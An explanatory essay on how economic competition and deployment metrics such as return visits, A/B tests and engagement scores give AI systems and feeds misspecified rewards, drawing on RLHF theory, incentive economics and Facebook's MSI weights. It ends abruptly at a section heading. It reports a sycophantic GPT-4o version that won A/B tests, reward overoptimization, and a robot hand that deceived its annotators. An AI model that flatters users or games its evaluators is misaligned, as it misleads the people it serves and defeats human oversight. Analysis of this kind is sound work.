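# How economic competition and deployment give AI systems the wrong rewards

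## Background: rewards, proxies and who chooses them

Most AI systems in commercial use learn their behaviour from a score, called the *reward*. Engineers choose what to score rather than writing out each chatbot reply or picking each video in a feed. An automatic procedure then adjusts the system many thousands of times to raise the score. The word "reward" also covers any business figure used to decide which of several finished versions to release, because choosing versions this way favours whatever behaviour raises the figure.

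What people want from a chatbot or a feed is hard to put into a number, so the reward is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as clicks, approval ratings or passed tests. A proxy does no harm while it rises and falls with how well the product gives people what they want. It is a *misspecified reward* if it can rise while the product gets worse at this. Sometimes a firm uses a misspecified reward because nobody knows how to measure anything better. In other cases, a firm has good judgements available but uses a cheaper or more profitable number, or every firm uses a number that suits it and outsiders are harmed. Competition and the ordinary circumstances of running a product can lead to misspecified rewards without anyone intending it.

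### From a training objective to a shipped version

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes machine learning as a process in which programmers supply an objective function, which scores behaviour, and a learning algorithm, which searches for parameters that score well. The objective for a video game can be the points on the screen, but nobody has a formula for "give this person good advice".

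Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way round this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, a model that had only learned to predict text. OpenAI used a screening test to pick 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for part of a set of about 13,000 training prompts. GPT-3 learned to imitate such answers. The contractors also ranked alternative outputs for a set of 33,000 prompts, and the engineers used the rankings to train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the engineers ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without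 human labels, using the reward model's score as the reward.

The step from rankings to scores usually relies on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that for a prompt $x$ a contractor prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$, and that the reward model gives each answer a score $r$. The formula sets the probability of that preference at

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

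If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. With a one-point gap, the higher-scoring answer's chance is 73%, and with a two-point gap it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over all the recorded comparisons. If the reward model scores one answer a point above the other, the loss is 0.31 when the contractor preferred the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 when the contractor preferred the other.

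Training then adjusts the chatbot to maximise its expected score, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. The penalty is needed because the reward model is fitted to a limited set of judgements, and a long enough search will find answers that it overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes how, with careless tuning, the learned reward keeps rising while the actual quality of the answers falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. It is closely related to what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

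A modest amount of good feedback can improve a model substantially. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, which was trained with human feedback, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is some evidence against a developer's claim that good feedback is too hard to get, although most of the prompts were everyday writing and question-answering tasks.

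OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company trains a ChatGPT update and then tests it before release. The reinforcement learning stage combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the result. A candidate model then goes through automatic tests, hands-on sessions with in-house experts, safety evaluations and finally a small A/B test, a live experiment that gives two versions to randomly chosen users and compares a metric. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

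A signal that is not used in training can still shape the product if the firm keeps whichever candidate model does better on it. One such choice carries little information, but the effects of many choices add up. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, each combining many small adjustments that it had tested separately.

### A review panel or return visits

A hypothetical firm sells a chatbot by monthly subscription. It could compare versions of the chatbot using a panel of trained reviewers who read whole conversations, check the facts, and ask some users a month later whether the advice helped. Or it could use the return rate, the share of users who come back within a week. The firm has a blunt version that tells users when their business plan has a flaw, and a warm version that tends to agree with them at the expense of accuracy, which is known as *sycophancy*. The panel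 prefers the blunt version in 56 out of 100 comparisons, but the warm version has a higher return rate, 43% compared with 41%.

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not judge ChatGPT's success by clicks or time spent, but that it does watch how regularly people come back, which it takes as a sign that they find the product useful. This is reasonable up to a point, since a useless chatbot loses its users. But people also return to a chatbot that flatters them, and a count of visits cannot distinguish the two reasons. This risk is realistic. The Decoder reports that in April 2025 one version of GPT-4o won OpenAI's A/B tests because users returned more often, despite a warning from the team in charge of the model's tone. Return visits are also closely tied to revenue. In a post about its business, OpenAI reports record daily and weekly user numbers alongside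 its case for advertising.

The panel is a proxy too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length guide to the method, calls all preference data a proxy, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists common problems with such data, including noise from annotators of uneven expertise. But the panel would catch the warm version, unlike the visit count. *Adequate feedback* means only that the developer has access to judgements that would distinguish wanted from unwanted behaviour if the developer used them.

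### Three different failures

Suppose users ask the chatbot for a long piece of software, and the panel cannot tell whether it is secure. This is an *oversight failure*, in which people cannot judge the output and so cannot give adequate feedback. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs.

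People already have difficulty judging what AI systems do. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. The paper also describes a robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. It instead learned to move into the annotators' line of sight to the object, because they could not tell the difference in a flat image. However, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked a problem through with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) still assumes that our true preferences are a function too hard for us to compute.

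In the choice between the blunt and the warm version, the panel can judge well, but the firm goes by return visits instead. We call this *substitution*. Researchers tend to group it with the oversight failure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did separate having the wrong objective from having one that is too expensive to evaluate often. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023), though, traces the problem of scalable oversight to both the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the inherent difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. Substitution needs a different remedy from the oversight failure, because better tools can help reviewers who are out of their depth but don't give a firm that ignores competent reviewers a reason to listen to them.

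Cost is the reason technical sources give most often for ignoring them. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that good preference data is expensive and slow to collect at scale. The guide to RLHF adds that annotators must judge outputs from the model being trained, so old judgements become outdated. Casper and colleagues consider the trade-off between cost and quality a fundamental limit of RLHF, and expect it to push companies to cut corners, for instance by taking free data from the users of their products.

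Cost can't fully explain why a large firm would rely on return visits instead of a panel, since a thousand panel comparisons at twenty minutes each and $40 an hour come to about $13,000. Precision is a more likely reason. With a thousand comparisons, the panel's result has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so a 0.6-point shift in its preference is too small to detect. An A/B test with a million users on each side has a standard error of about 0.07 points on the difference in return rates, so a gain of 0.2 points is easy to detect. If the firm makes ten small changes, each of which adds 0.2 points of return visits and loses 0.6 points with the panel, it moves roughly from the blunt version to the warm one without the panel finding a clear difference at any step. The panel would have found one if the firm had asked it to compare the last version with the first. Speed and revenue also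 favor return visits, which come in within a week, while the panel's follow-up takes a month.

Real cases are rarely so clear-cut. OpenAI writes that before it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, while the A/B tests looked good. The company launched the update, rolled it back within days and called the launch the wrong decision. It has since retired the model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. OpenAI had the better judgement available from its testers, but that judgement was vague and no pre-release test tracked sycophancy, so people could disagree about how adequate the feedback was.

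The remaining failure can happen even when nothing is measured badly. Suppose every chatbot firm trains its product to write excellent job applications. The applicants and firms are pleased, and the panel approves. But employers now receive five times as many letters, all polished, and can no longer tell from a letter who wants the job. This is a *spillover*, in which each reward suits its owner but the combined result harms others. Economists call the harm an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes an AI system as creating an externality when it affects others without their agreement or compensation.

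Some spillovers come from one person or firm that could stop them. Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, who builds a recommender to maximise engagement (measured use, such as clicks or time spent) on a social network and carries on after learning that it polarises politics. Other spillovers would continue even if one firm stopped contributing to them. If one chatbot firm stopped writing application letters, for example, applicants would use another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "structural risk" for harms that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. Andrew Critch describes a similar idea, "robust agent-agnostic processes", which keep their course whichever agents carry out the steps. Not every spillover is a failure. A firm that wins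 customers with a better product hurts its rivals, but Korinek and Balwit point out that society accepts this so long as consumers benefit and the firm obeys the law.

Better methods of judging AI output would greatly reduce oversight failures. They would help little with substitution or spillovers, because those problems come from developers' incentives about what to use and whom to consider.

### Aligned with whom?

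The warm chatbot may not be misaligned on the usual definitions. Hubinger and colleagues split the alignment problem in two. *Outer alignment* means that the training objective matches the goal the programmers intend. If the trained system itself pursues a goal, *inner alignment* means that this goal matches the training objective. In their toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors, but all the doors in training are red, so the agent may have learned to head for red things. Substitution and spillovers are outer alignment problems, because they arise in the choice of the reward itself.

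But if the firm's managers want return visits, and its engineers train the chatbot on return visits, the objective matches the intention. Outer alignment is perfect, and users still get bad advice. In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) judges whether a system's goals correspond to the designer's by whether the designer is happy that it has them. The chatbot passes this test because the firm's designers are happy with its goal.

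One reward can therefore be good or bad depending on whose interests are considered. Rewarding return visits serves the developer but fails the user who needed to hear about the flaw in the business plan, as well as third parties such as the relative who lent the money. Rewarding the panel's verdict serves the user better, but a panel that considers only whether users got what they needed would approve the job applications. Korinek and Balwit draw a similar distinction between direct alignment, with the goals of whoever operates the system, and social alignment, with the goals of society, including everyone the system affects. They don't treat the user as a separate category, although the user of a commercial chatbot is usually not its operator and much of the argument over consumer products concerns the user.

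They also show that definitions of alignment often don't say who should choose an AI's goals. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition refers to what an operator wants, even if that harms others. Stuart Russell and Brian Christian write of "our" objectives or what "we" want, without saying who "we" are. Ouyang and colleagues were more careful, describing InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

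The narrow definition is a reasonable way to divide the work. Dung adopts it for clarity, to separate a technical problem from the larger one of making AI beneficial, and grants that a system faithful to malicious designers could do great harm. Shah and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, define misalignment against the developer's intent and leave structural risks out of scope because these often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply. However, a developer could solve alignment under this definition and still release the warm version.

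A firm might argue that its interests match its users'. OpenAI says "Our goals are aligned with yours", reasoning that people who get real help will keep subscribing. This could be true. It is most plausible where users can tell good help from bad before they renew, and least plausible for flattery, which people enjoy while it misleads them.

### Three questions for any case

Stories about bad rewards run together easily, and three questions help to keep them apart.

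1. Was adequate feedback available to the developer?
2. Did the developer train or select on another signal instead?
3. Was competition the reason, or would a monopolist have done the same?

The best evidence on availability comes from inside the firm, such as a team's objection or a test result that someone overruled. Hindsight is weaker evidence, because harm that is obvious after a million conversations may have been hard to see after a thousand. Release decisions matter as well as training when judging the choice of signal, because a firm can truthfully deny that it trains on return visits and still use them to choose every version it releases.

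Competition is the hardest to pin down. If our invented firm had the whole market, the panel would cost just as much, the A/B test would be just as precise, and subscriptions would still depend on people coming back. These are *structural pressures*, features of the market or of deployment that push any developer towards a proxy, even one without rivals. A monopolist has more freedom to resist them, because it can wait a month for the panel and won't lose users annoyed by the blunt version to a flattering competitor. But users who have seen through the warm version can't switch to an honest competitor either, so rivalry could make the reward worse or better. Shah and colleagues mention the danger of a race to the bottom on safety under competitive pressure, but the presence of competitors does not establish that such a race took place.

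Competition probably caused a firm's decision if the firm moved a launch forward because of a rival's release date, or dropped a safeguard after losing users to a product without one. If the firm was already choosing versions by how often users came back when it had no serious rival, that practice had another cause.

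## Economists on paying for what can be measured, 1975 to 2016

Long before chatbot firms faced the same choice, employers had to decide whether to base rewards on a convenient number or on a vaguer judgement of good work. A school can pay its teachers by test scores, and a bank can pay its traders by this year's profit. Economists and other social scientists have worked out when such rewards do harm and when competition between employers makes the harm worse.

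### Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell

The management scholar Steven Kerr gave the problem its best-known name in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1975), which described organisations whose rewards worked against their own goals. Talking About Organizations' *Reward Systems*, a podcast episode about the article, mentions examples from politics, war, business and the public sector. Universities, a standard case, hope for good teaching but mostly reward research. Right Attitudes (2016), a management blog, adds that nobody punishes mediocre teaching, so professors who are short of time spend less of it on their students. Kerr (1995) opened his update of the article by claiming that people, like monkeys and rats, find out which activities earn rewards and then do "(or at least pretend to do)" those things, often neglecting almost everything else.

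Boettger and Greer (1994) replied, in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and can have good reasons to reward one while hoping for the other. One of their examples is the police department, where some of the practical work is closer to social work.

The economist Charles Goodhart reached a similar idea through monetary policy. In the 1970s, central banks tried to control the economy by limiting the growth of a chosen measure of money, relying on its past statistical links with things like spending. In an account reproduced in Central Bank Online's *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart writes that the oil shock, high inflation and property boom and bust of 1973 and 1974 could be expected to weaken these links somewhat, but that the links seemed to break down most for the measures the authorities had targeted.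 He therefore joked at a 1975 conference in Sydney that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". Comparing targeted measures with others gives better evidence than a single failed target would, although central banks did not choose their targets at random.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), a paper on government programmes, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law. One of his cases was the Vietnam War, in which American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead. This gave units a reason to inflate the count and to list dead civilians as fighters.

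The officer's body count is itself false, so a better audit would help. An audit would do nothing for the professor's students, because the publications are real and the damage is to the teaching. None of the three authors' laws or slogans shows how strong a reward should be, though, and dropping every imperfect measure would leave most organisations with none.

### Why a weak bonus can be best

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why most employers paid fixed wages, even when they had good measures of output. The economic theory of the time implied that employers should use performance pay widely. Their explanation was that most jobs consist of several tasks, and a bonus for one task also affects how a worker divides attention among the rest.

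Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers by test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the basic skills on the test, and argued that a fixed salary would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to the state test to improve her own rating.

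The core of the model takes a few lines. A worker puts effort $e_1$ into a task the employer can measure and $e_2$ into a task the employer can't. The function $C(e_1,e_2)$ is the cost of this effort to the worker, after subtracting any pleasure in the work. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus $\beta$ for each unit of output on task 1. The worker adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns:

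$$C_1 = \beta, \qquad C_2 = 0,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of slightly more effort on each task. The second condition can hold at a positive level of effort because people do some work without extra pay. A teacher on a fixed salary still teaches. If the employer now raises the bonus a little, differentiating the two conditions gives

$$\frac{de_1}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}} > 0, \qquad \frac{de_2}{d\beta} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}\cdot\frac{de_1}{d\beta}.$$

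The term $C_{12}$ measures how much harder one task becomes as the worker puts more effort into the other. If it is positive, as when both tasks use the same hours and attention, a higher bonus on task 1 reduces effort on task 2. If it is negative, as when preparing one lesson makes the next one easier, a higher bonus on task 1 raises effort on both.

The employer wants the bonus that gives the largest total benefit to both sides. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the value of slightly more effort on each task, $\sigma^2$ the noise in the measurement and $\rho$ the worker's dislike of risky pay. The best bonus is

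$$\beta^* = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+\rho\sigma^2\,(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

The top of the fraction is the value of more measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The bottom grows with the noise, because the employer has to compensate a worker for unpredictable pay. Better measurement of task 1 reduces only the bottom. If the top is zero or negative, the employer shouldn't pay a bonus even with a perfect measure. So a precise A/B test doesn't justify rewarding return visits strongly if doing so displaces something more valuable.

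Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without these, and the builder can move attention freely between tasks, then any bonus for punctuality, however small, draws all the builder's attention to it. So the best contract is a fixed fee, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

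Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits the fact that bonuses for finishing on time are rare in home remodelling and common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. They acknowledge that such bonuses may also be rare in remodelling because homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void the bonus clause. Their evidence from fast food is harder to explain in other ways. Franchise owners kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus on sales or profit. In the model, this is because a franchise owner also owns the long-term value of the business and has a reason to protect it, while a salaried manager on a large sales bonus might run it down.

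Besides weakening the bonus, employers can split the job, so that one person does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a steady wage. They can also forbid distracting activities, which is how Holmstrom and Milgrom explain much of the rigidity of bureaucracies. But some tasks can't be split, as with a factory worker paid by the piece, who can always work faster by taking less care.

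### A worked example

The following numbers are our own. Suppose the cost of effort is

$$C(e_1,e_2) = \tfrac12(e_1^2+e_2^2) + k\,e_1e_2,$$

where $k$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the tasks compete for the worker's energy. The worker also gets a satisfaction of $m$ from each unit of effort on either task, which we write separately here instead of subtracting it from the cost. With a bonus $\beta$ on task 1 alone, the worker chooses

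$$e_1 = \frac{m}{1+k} + \frac{\beta}{1-k^2}, \qquad e_2 = \frac{m}{1+k} - \frac{k\beta}{1-k^2}.$$

Let $m=1$ and $k=0.5$, and let a unit of task 2 be worth three times as much as a unit of task 1.

| Bonus | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 | Total effort | Value of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

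Output on task 1 triples, so an employer who looks only at that task would call the bonus a success. The worker also works harder overall, but the total value of the worker's output falls by a quarter.

If the tasks are worth $v_1$ and $v_2$ per unit, each extra unit of bonus changes the value of output by $(v_1-kv_2)/(1-k^2)$. The value therefore falls whenever

$$v_2 > \frac{v_1}{k}.$$

With $k=0.5$, a bonus does harm only if task 2, the unmeasured task, is worth more than twice as much as task 1. If the tasks hardly compete, $k$ is close to zero and task 2 has to be worth many times as much as task 1.

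The condition holds only while the worker still puts some effort into task 2. In this example, the value of output starts to rise again once the bonus exceeds 1, and it is back to 2.67 at a bonus of 1.67. By then the worker's cost of effort has risen from 0.67 to 3.56, so the two sides together are much worse off.

### When employers compete for talent

An employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can choose the weak bonus. In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) ask what happens when employers compete for the same workers. Their workers also have a measurable task, such as sales or trading profits, and an unmeasured one, such as cooperation or avoiding excessive risk. Unlike in the earlier model, workers differ in talent, so some produce more measured output than others for the same effort, and employers can't tell in advance who they are.

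If employers could see talent, competition would raise fixed wages and leave bonuses at the efficient level. When talent is hidden, a firm that offers a high fixed wage to attract talented people also attracts others who claim to be talented. A high bonus rate avoids this because it is worth more to people who produce more. Firms therefore compete for talent through bonuses, and talented workers shift effort away from work that isn't measured.

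We can apply Bénabou and Tirole's formulas to the worker in our example. Suppose both tasks are now worth 1 per unit. With this worker's effort costs, the best bonus is $v_1-kv_2$, or 0.5. Suppose also that a quarter of workers are talented and produce an extra sixth of a unit of measured output. Under perfect competition, workers receive the full value of what they produce. With a bonus of 0.5, talented workers would get half the value of their extra output through the bonus and the other half, 0.083, as a higher fixed wage. Less talented workers could take the same contract and gain the 0.083. If firms raise the bonus in that contract to 0.75, the extra fixed pay shrinks to 0.042. Less talented workers who took it would lose exactly that much from the worse balance of effort, so they would no longer gain by pretending to be talented. But the talented workers now put half as much effort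 into the unmeasured task, 0.17 instead of 0.33.

An employer with no rivals makes the opposite mistake and sets the bonus for less talented workers too low. Talented workers could always take the contract meant for those workers, so the employer makes it less attractive to them to avoid overpaying them. In our example, it cuts the bonus from 0.5 to 0.46. The total loss is about a twelfth of the loss under perfect competition.

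Bénabou and Tirole then consider levels of competition between a single employer and perfect competition. They find that total welfare rises and then falls as competition increases. More competition first corrects bonuses that are too small, until both groups of workers have the right bonus, and then makes talented workers' bonuses too large. Perfect competition can be better or worse than a single employer. It is worse when the unmeasured task is important, effort on one task takes a lot of effort away from the other, talented workers are scarce and the difference in talent is small. The welfare measure includes only workers and employers, so the result does not depend on harm to outsiders. If neglect of the unmeasured task also hurts customers or taxpayers, the case against intense competition is stronger.

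A firm that raises its bonus doesn't bear the cost to its rivals, which have to distort their own bonuses to keep their staff. A cap on bonuses can restore the efficient outcome in the model, but it can also backfire if firms switch to more wasteful ways of attracting talented people, such as letting them do outside consulting.

The harm from competition between employers depends on several assumptions. The two tasks have to compete for workers' effort, since otherwise more competition between employers is better. The less talented workers have to be numerous enough for the market to settle on stable contracts, which in our example means at least two thirds of the workforce. Workers also have to differ in talent, because if they differ only in how much they care about the unmeasured task, the distortion disappears and competition is harmless or helpful.

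Bénabou and Tirole also consider a version in which employers can measure and reward both tasks, but one measure is noisier and workers dislike risk. Competition raises both bonuses, yet effort on the task with the noisier measure can still fall because the other bonus rises by more. Each firm would like to use more deferred pay, which rewards long-run results, but doing so is unprofitable unless its rivals do the same. Neither model comes closer to substitution than this version, in which competition leads firms to give the better signal too little weight.

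There is better evidence that competition increases performance pay than that unmeasured work suffers as a result. Bénabou and Tirole cite research by Cuñat and Guadalupe on two deregulations of American banking, after which variable pay rose and fixed pay fell. They also cite Lazear's study of a glass company that replaced hourly wages with piece rates. Productivity rose by 44%, and about half of the gain came from changes in who joined and who left, so performance pay attracts productive people. Sandy Weill, the former head of Citigroup, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that banks felt they had to match each other's pay or lose their people, but he had an obvious interest in blaming the market. In a 2013 survey for a securities law firm, 26% of financial professionals thought their firm's pay plans encouraged people to break the law or compromise their ethics. The survey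 recorded opinions, and it can't be used to separate the effect of competition from other causes.

### What carries over to AI training

Neither model is about AI, and the comparison is our own. The most obvious difference is that an AI system doesn't get tired, so rewarding one kind of behaviour won't leave it with less energy for another. Something else has to make the two goals conflict. With flattery, the conflict is in the answer itself, since a chatbot can't praise a business plan as flawless and also point out its flaw. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell later derived a similar conflict for AI from limited resources.

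The penalty that developers use to keep a model close to its starting point can take the place of the effort cost. Let $\beta$ now be the strength of the reward relative to this penalty, $r$ the reward for an answer, and $q$ some quality that the reward leaves out. If training worked perfectly, the model would give each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\beta r}$. The average of $q$ then changes with $\beta$ according to

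$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{d\beta} = \mathrm{Cov}(q,r),$$

where the covariance is taken over the answers that the model currently gives. If the answers with higher rewards tend to be less accurate, a stronger reward makes the model less accurate. If rewards and accuracy go together, a stronger reward improves both. The covariance can also start out positive and turn negative as $\beta$ grows, which is one way that overoptimization can arise.

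So the case for weak incentives carries over, under the same kind of condition. A developer can weaken the reward by raising the penalty or stopping training early, and the model then keeps more of what it learned from example answers, much as a teacher on a fixed salary goes on teaching. Models have no counterpart to a worker's dislike of risky pay, so that reason for weak incentives doesn't apply. Splitting the job carries over in part, because a developer can train one model on code that automatic tests can check and use a weaker reward for another, but can't make one model responsible for an answer's accuracy and another for its agreeableness.

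Bénabou and Tirole's result applies much less to AI systems. A chatbot has no outside job offer, and a developer doesn't need to set a high reward to keep it from leaving or to find out how talented it is. Their mechanism could apply to the engineers if AI firms competed for them with bonuses tied to figures such as user growth. It doesn't fit users, even though they can leave and firms compete for them. The model depends on bonuses that appeal more to talented people than to others, and a flattering chatbot doesn't sort its users in this way. The hill-shaped result is therefore not evidence that competition for users makes chatbots worse.

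## Engagement as the objective of feeds and video sites, 2012 to 2026

Video sites and social networks chose what to show people based on clicks and viewing time years before anyone sold a chatbot subscription. The results are better documented than they are for chatbots, because employees have leaked internal tests and outside researchers have run experiments on users.

A feed has to pick a few posts out of thousands. The usual method is to predict how likely a user is to do various things with each post, such as liking it or replying to it, and to give each action a weight. The score of post $i$ for user $u$ is then roughly

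$$\text{score}(i,u)=\sum_k w_k\,P(u \text{ does } k \text{ with } i),$$

and the posts with the highest scores go to the top. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe Twitter's system of April 2023, which predicted ten actions, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Machine learning supplies the probabilities, but people at the company choose the weights.

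### YouTube moves from views to watch time

In early 2011, YouTube's engineers were training its recommendation system to maximise clicks. Business Insider reports that views surged, but users often hopped quickly from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. YouTube later joked about the "cleavage thumbnails" that had done well under this system. In March 2012, it announced new recommendations based on time watched, in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*. It moved its search results to the same measure later that year, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*.

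The new measure was watch time, which covered the minutes a viewer spent on the suggested video and on the videos that followed. Creators therefore couldn't score better simply by making shorter videos that more people finished. YouTube argued in a post explaining the change that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. It also had commercial reasons. The average household watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had "a lot of growing to do", and more watching brought in more revenue for its partners.

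Watch time corrected a fault in counting views, which gave full credit for a viewer who clicked on a misleading thumbnail and left after a few seconds. It is less useful for distinguishing a viewer who is glad to have watched for three hours from one who meant to go to bed. YouTube's evidence of success was that total viewing time and the average length of a view went up, but both would have risen whether or not viewers were glad to have watched for longer.

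### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook appeared to turn away from time spent as a goal. Mark Zuckerberg said that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and that he expected time on the site to fall. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described the aim as connecting people more and having them consume less media in isolation. By the end of the month, changes to the feed had cut time on Facebook by about 5%, according to Fortune's *People spend less time on Facebook after News Feed changes* (2018). Nieman Lab reported that Zuckerberg put the reduction at roughly 50 million hours a day.

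Falling user activity gave the company another motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal memos about a fall in likes, comments and reshares during 2017 and a much longer decline in posts about people's own lives. Employees feared that users might eventually leave altogether.

Facebook's answer was a score called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the weights from an internal note of December 2017:

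| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| Comment, message or reshare of some substance | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz put an RSVP at 30 points but otherwise agree. "Substance" meant about five different words, or in some cases a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

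Under these weights, a hypothetical holiday photo with 100 likes from friends would earn 100 points. A post about immigration with 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 10 long comments, most of them insults, would earn 370 points among friends (20 + 50 + 300) and 111 among strangers, more than the photo in both cases.

Facebook had little more than a month to set the weights. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would then post. The weights therefore reflected both what users valued and what kept them active. Many users said they placed little value on having their posts reshared, but Facebook gave a reshare with a sentence attached the same weight as a comment. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society,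 pointed out that the survey didn't seem to cover the content of posts and comments at all.

In Facebook's tests, the score slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent declined, but the 2019 note that Metz describes lists time in the feed among the measures that rose.

Complaints about the feed's content came quickly. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Publishers and parties had obvious reasons to blame Facebook for their own choices, but the company's research supported their complaints. In surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said that their feeds had worsened. That November,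 a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts drew more negative comments, and that the pattern held well beyond BuzzFeed.

The parties' complaints describe both a bad measure and its effects on people outside Facebook. Spanish parties told Facebook that they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. A party that stopped attacking would probably have lost reach to opponents who continued, and voters who never used Facebook still had to live with the resulting politics.

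Facebook's staff proposed several fixes, including an end to boosting posts that were likely to travel down long chains of reshares. The company made this change for civic and health content in the spring of 2020, after early tests showed that it reduced false posts. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, asked Zuckerberg about going further. She reported that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The company was therefore judging the fixes by their effect on MSI, the score they were meant to correct.

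### The angry reaction

In 2017, each of Facebook's five new reaction emojis counted as much as five likes. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook cut the weight to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020, and in September 2020 cut the weight of the angry reaction alone to zero. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the article's emphasis on anger, since "love" had the same weight at the start. The objection fairly describes what Facebook intended. But by 2019 the company's data scientists knew that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts, and Facebook kept the weight high after staff had proposed lowering it more than once.

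Commercial pressure doesn't explain this delay well, because Facebook kept the harmful weight for three years without any measurable benefit to itself. After it cut the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content. Their activity didn't change, probably because angry clicks had contributed few points. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so even at five points each the angry clicks came to only about 3% of the points from likes. One employee blamed the delay on caution about treating some emotions differently from others.

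### The "bad for the world" test

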